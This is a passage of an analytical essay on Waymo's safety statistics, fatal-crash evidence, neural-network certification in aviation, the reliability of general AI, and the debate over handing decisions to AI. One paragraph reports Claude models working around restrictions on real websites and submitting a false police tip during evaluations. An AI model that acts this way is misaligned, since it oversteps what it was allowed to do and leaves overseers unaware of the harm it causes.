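| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo takes the human crash rates from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives most weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate by almost half, because the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The count of three serious crashes is small, but 58 were expected at human rates, which is enough to show a large reduction. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between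 about 85% and 99%.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of Waymo's safety record who conceded that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo". In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Operators must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one.

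Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The result varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

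The institute made its own judgements, but the mileage figures and crash accounts it used came from the companies. It also could not correct for empty cars. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody on board. Jang (2026) estimated the effect of empty cars in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using driverless crashes from several operators. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 66% of human-driven crashes caused an injury, compared with 28% of driverless ones. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap.

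Empty cars therefore make driverless crashes look milder, but they cannot explain the whole drop in injury crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Pedestrians and cyclists are also just as vulnerable to an empty car as to a full one.

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that their study compares Waymo with how people actually drive, not how well they could drive. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver would need a different comparison, for which there is little good data.

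### Too few miles to compare deaths

The evidence on fatal crashes is much weaker because they are so rare. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

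Since then Waymo's cars have been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this death rate was higher than that of average Americans, who drive about 80 million miles for every death.

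The choice of measure can reverse that result. If two cars collide and one person dies, the crash adds one death to the national total but involves two vehicles. A company's record includes every fatal crash that involves one of its cars, so the fairer comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes. By the institute's figures, there was one such vehicle per 45 million miles on city streets, compared with one per 63 million for Waymo. Neither comparison proves much, because two crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 18 million miles and one in 520 million.

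In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor, used the rule of three to estimate that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo has already been in two fatal crashes, which raises the requirement to about 630 million miles, and another would raise it further. Koopman later estimated that a clear comparison would need around two billion miles. Waymo added about 144 million miles between September 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach two billion in about nine years. The company agrees that it has not yet driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

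A dispute in New York shows how easily a comparison based on few crashes can mislead. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* announced a study, written with researchers at Hunter College, that compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's for-hire drivers. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, the study found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 1.5 times theirs. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replied that a single crash made up a third of the case against Waymo. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of them bumped an empty, stationary Waymo.

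The whole case is based on only three crashes, so a measured ratio of 1.5 could reflect a true ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. Three crashes are enough to show that Waymo does far better than a benchmark of 58 crashes, but not enough to rank it against professional drivers whose crash rate is similarly low.

### What the crash rates leave out

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. There were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have affected a crash rate. Waymo's published comparison also excludes freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them.

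Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and the changes Waymo made before returning to freeways in late July did not work well enough. It is partly reassuring that an outside body noticed a fault and stopped the service before anyone died, which regulators failed to do with the 737 MAX. The episode also shows that a record on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars will perform on other roads.

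Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a new version may have new faults. Waymo replies that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests every release before using it. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean that the record is better evidence for Waymo's method of developing software than for the version on the road today.

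The fallback is also hard to assess. When a car can't handle a situation, remote staff can help, and the car can usually stop, as a lift can. But in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and caused many Waymos to stop at once, blocking major junctions. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that safety claims mean little without information about how much the remote staff do. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice.

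Zipper also warns that cheap and pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more, so that total crashes rise even if each mile is safer. This is unlikely for injury crashes, because if driverless cars have 80% fewer of them per mile, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replace for the total to rise. The same calculation can't yet be done for deaths.

The case for letting driverless cars drive on city streets is already strong when judged by injuries. The cars don't have to be nearly perfect, because the usual alternative is a human driver. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement.

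### Crash dilemmas and ordinary caution

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has often focused on a much rarer situation, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must "choose" whom to hit. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories who played an online game. A typical screen showed a car with failed brakes that would kill one group if it went straight and another if it swerved. Players strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries.

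An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry had reached a different view a year earlier. It put human life ahead of animals and property, and accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. But it prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Germany wrote a similar prohibition into its 2021 law on autonomous driving. Many of the game's players favoured distinctions that the commission prohibited. The players were volunteers and included a disproportionate number of young men, but even a representative survey would not have shown which rule was right, because a majority may prefer a rule that is unfair to old people.

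The game and the commission dealt with a choice that a car may almost never face. The game's players knew exactly who would die, but a real car has only uncertain estimates. Its best option is usually to brake in its lane. The Waymo was stationary in 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view, raise harder and more important questions. Suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, half a second after detecting a hazard. Its stopping distance is

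d = v × 0.5 + v²/(2 × 7)

where v is the speed in metres per second. At 25 miles an hour the car needs 14.5 metres, and at 30 it needs 19.5. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time and the faster one hits the child at about 18 miles an hour.

The slower speed adds 24 seconds per mile. If each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides included one such mile, passengers would lose about 3,300 hours a week. Engineers decide how many hours of delay are worth one injured child whenever they set a speed, a following distance or the gap a car needs before turning across traffic. The passengers gain the time but the child bears the risk, and that is a larger difference from aviation than any crash dilemma.

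A human driver makes the same trade-off many times a day, mostly without thinking. In software, one setting applies to thousands of cars, and a company under pressure from impatient customers can change it overnight. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, a blog post about a Wall Street Journal story, called it baffling that Waymo was making its cars drive more like people when the cars' existing behaviour seemed so safe. One good reason can be that other drivers may run into a car that hesitates when they expect it to go. Speed limits already set part of the balance, and regulators could set the rest publicly in advance, as they do with minimum heights for landing in fog.

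### Software that engineers did not specify

Driverless cars also differ from autopilots in how engineers make the software. The autopilot that turns an aircraft to a heading follows a rule such as "bank = 1.5 × error". An engineer chose the 1.5, can explain why, and can calculate what the aircraft will do with it. A neural network, the kind of software that recognises a pedestrian in a camera image, consists of many small units that each compute something like

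output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are inputs, such as the brightness of points in the image, and f is a simple fixed function. The weights w and the constant b come from training. A computer runs the network on labelled examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The finished network may have millions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason.

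Several of the usual steps for approving aircraft software don't work for a neural network trained to recognize runways. Nobody can write complete requirements for what a runway looks like from every angle in every light. The training images serve as the requirements instead, so anything missing from the images is missing from the requirements. Engineers can trace the training procedure, but not which weights meet a particular requirement, such as handling wet runways at dusk.

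The usual tests of every line and condition in the code are also much less informative for a neural network. The program that runs the network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image uses nearly all of that code. A network could pass these tests and still mistake a motorway for a runway. A second network may not be much help as a backup, because two networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes.

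A neural network whose weights engineers have fixed before installation can give the same answer to the same image every time. For such a network, it is misleading to describe AI as "fundamentally non-deterministic", as *WG-114* does. That is a committee page from EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards. The difficulty is predicting what the network will do with an image that nobody has tested.

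EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as guidance on how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

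The approach behind it, which EASA calls learning assurance, moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the network will work, such as the kinds of runway, weather and camera angle. It must then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the network on separate data, and check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as in the laboratory. In operation, a monitor should detect inputs outside the defined conditions. If engineers cannot explain the network well enough, they must limit the harm it can do.

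This gives regulators something to inspect, but testing on separate data still provides only statistical evidence. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in a million takes three million independent test cases without an error. Most networks could not be shown to meet an even stricter target, so the argument for using one in a critical function would need other support. One option is to add a simple, traceable program that rejects the network's dangerous outputs. This works well for a bank angle, because any engineer can state the limit, but badly for a network that identifies runways, because the simple program cannot recognise a runway either.

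In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposed a step-by-step approach, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It separated systems that stop learning before installation from those that continue to learn in service, which are much harder to approve because they keep changing after they are tested. The FAA also intends to rely on industry standards, but the main one is late. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first task was to determine whether existing standards suited machine learning, the subject of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

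The standard that should fill the gaps is numbered ED-324 in Europe. In a presentation for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but in early December 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft due on the last day of the year. The first approvals will probably be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them to cover systems that warn of a runway overrun, then systems that detect other aircraft. In both cases the crew still flies the aircraft, and a missed warning leaves them in roughly the same position as having no system.

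American law does not require a regulator to approve a car's driving software in the way the FAA approves an autopilot. Waymo relies first on its own structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which it calls a safety case, and then on its cars' growing safety record. Such a record is more useful for cars than for aircraft because ordinary car crashes are common enough to count, so Waymo could show an improvement over human drivers in injury crashes within a few years. However, building that record on public roads makes other road users part of the test without their agreement.

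### Machines without a fixed task

A driverless car's software may be learned, but its job is still to drive. A general AI system may translate a menu for one user and reorganise a company's accounts for the next. With each request, the user sets a new goal in ordinary language and leaves most of its limits unstated, which was Greene's worry about open-ended tasks.

A general AI system lacks operating limits that a user could check, the way a flight crew checks the wind before an automatic landing. It may fail because of the subject, the length of the task, an odd detail in a picture or the wording of the question, and the user often can't tell beforehand which of these will matter.

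In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues measured how uneven AI models' reliability is by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

A simple model shows why the two figures can both be accurate. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right with probability

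0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

At the same rate, it would complete 50 steps without an error only 22% of the time, unless it or someone else caught the mistakes. Everyday reliability is probably higher, because real errors are not independent and Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company could decide not to rely on a model's reading of pictures, which is the closest thing here to a usable operating limit. But a pilot who got one landing in seven wrong under slightly different conditions would not be allowed to fly.

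Greater ability does not necessarily solve this, because it can also change how a system fails. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including on sites run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An autopilot disconnects and hands over to the crew when its data stop making sense. A system that treats an obstacle as a problem to solve may carry on, and the people responsible may not know that anything has gone wrong.

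In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*; both October 2026). The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It deserves credit for publishing the cases, but this also means the public learned of them from the company whose product was at fault.

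People who use a general AI system can supply some of the conditions it lacks by giving it one narrow task, restricting the websites and files it can reach, and checking the result before anything depends on it. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, for example, a conventional program can check every step, so it hardly matters how often the model fails before it succeeds. No program can check advice on whether to leave a marriage or close a hospital in this way, so the same model can qualify as the default for writing the proof but not for giving the advice.

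### The dispute over "life-critical" decisions

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 25, 2026, reported a disagreement among AI companies about whether people should hand decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It cited a February interview with the New York Times in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured handing "life-critical" decisions to AI, though he said society would need time to adapt. Elsewhere he said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

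Mills also reported, citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive much less, and that refusing to hand over control in similar cases would be irrational or even unethical. Amodei's quotations are on the record, but the account of employees' views rests on unnamed sources, so it is hard to judge how common those views are.

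Rival executives objected, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI described support for a handover as a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety, though he added that not all of them welcome it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected on religious grounds, saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, not robots.

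Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying he would never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern, but had a mixed view of letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought that automating such tasks further would often be desirable and save many lives, but accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop, for instance to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

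Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report. Anthropic and its rivals all sell AI, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so none of them was a neutral judge.

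Amodei's and Altman's stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Both reject government by AI, and both sell systems that do more and more of people's work. The slogan of human control is also too simple. Airline crews must follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions, but few people would call that a loss of self-determination, because regulators made the rule and can change it.

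### Does the line between tasks and government hold?

Amodei's distinction works well for the cases he chose. A cancer drug either shrinks tumours in a trial or does not, and a regulator decides whether to approve it, whoever designed it. When a car drives itself, the passenger still sets the destination and the state still sets the rules. An AI system that designs drugs or drives better than a person therefore takes no authority from anyone, except over choices such as how much caution to trade for speed.

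Whether a decision is life-critical is a much less useful dividing line. Landing in fog is life-critical, and people agree about the goal. Deciding which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care is just as critical, but it depends on whether to favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first. A hospital could give that decision to a machine with an excellent record of predicting who will survive, but the record would not show that survival is the right basis for the choice. The decision would still belong to people if the hospital first adopted a published rule and the machine only applied it. A machine that worked out its own rule would be governing in a small way, even if the hospital described the work as a task.

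Two of the examples in Mills's first report are borderline cases. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Paying out money is a task, but these systems would also decide what deserves a reward, which is among the main things that governments do. Amodei also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. Such weapons would not only perform the task of hitting a chosen target but also decide who may be killed. He presented both as possibilities, not plans, but they show that an honest description of a system's task may leave out the most important decision it makes.

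The distinction can also fail gradually. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. This could happen without any single step that looks like handing over government. Suppose a city lets an AI system time its traffic lights, while the council decides how to balance buses against cars. That is a task under Amodei's definition. Now suppose the staff who once set the lights by hand leave and are not replaced, and the same system later advises the council on that balance. The councillors can still vote, but they may no longer be able to tell whether the system is carrying out their decision, or to run the lights without it if they disagree.
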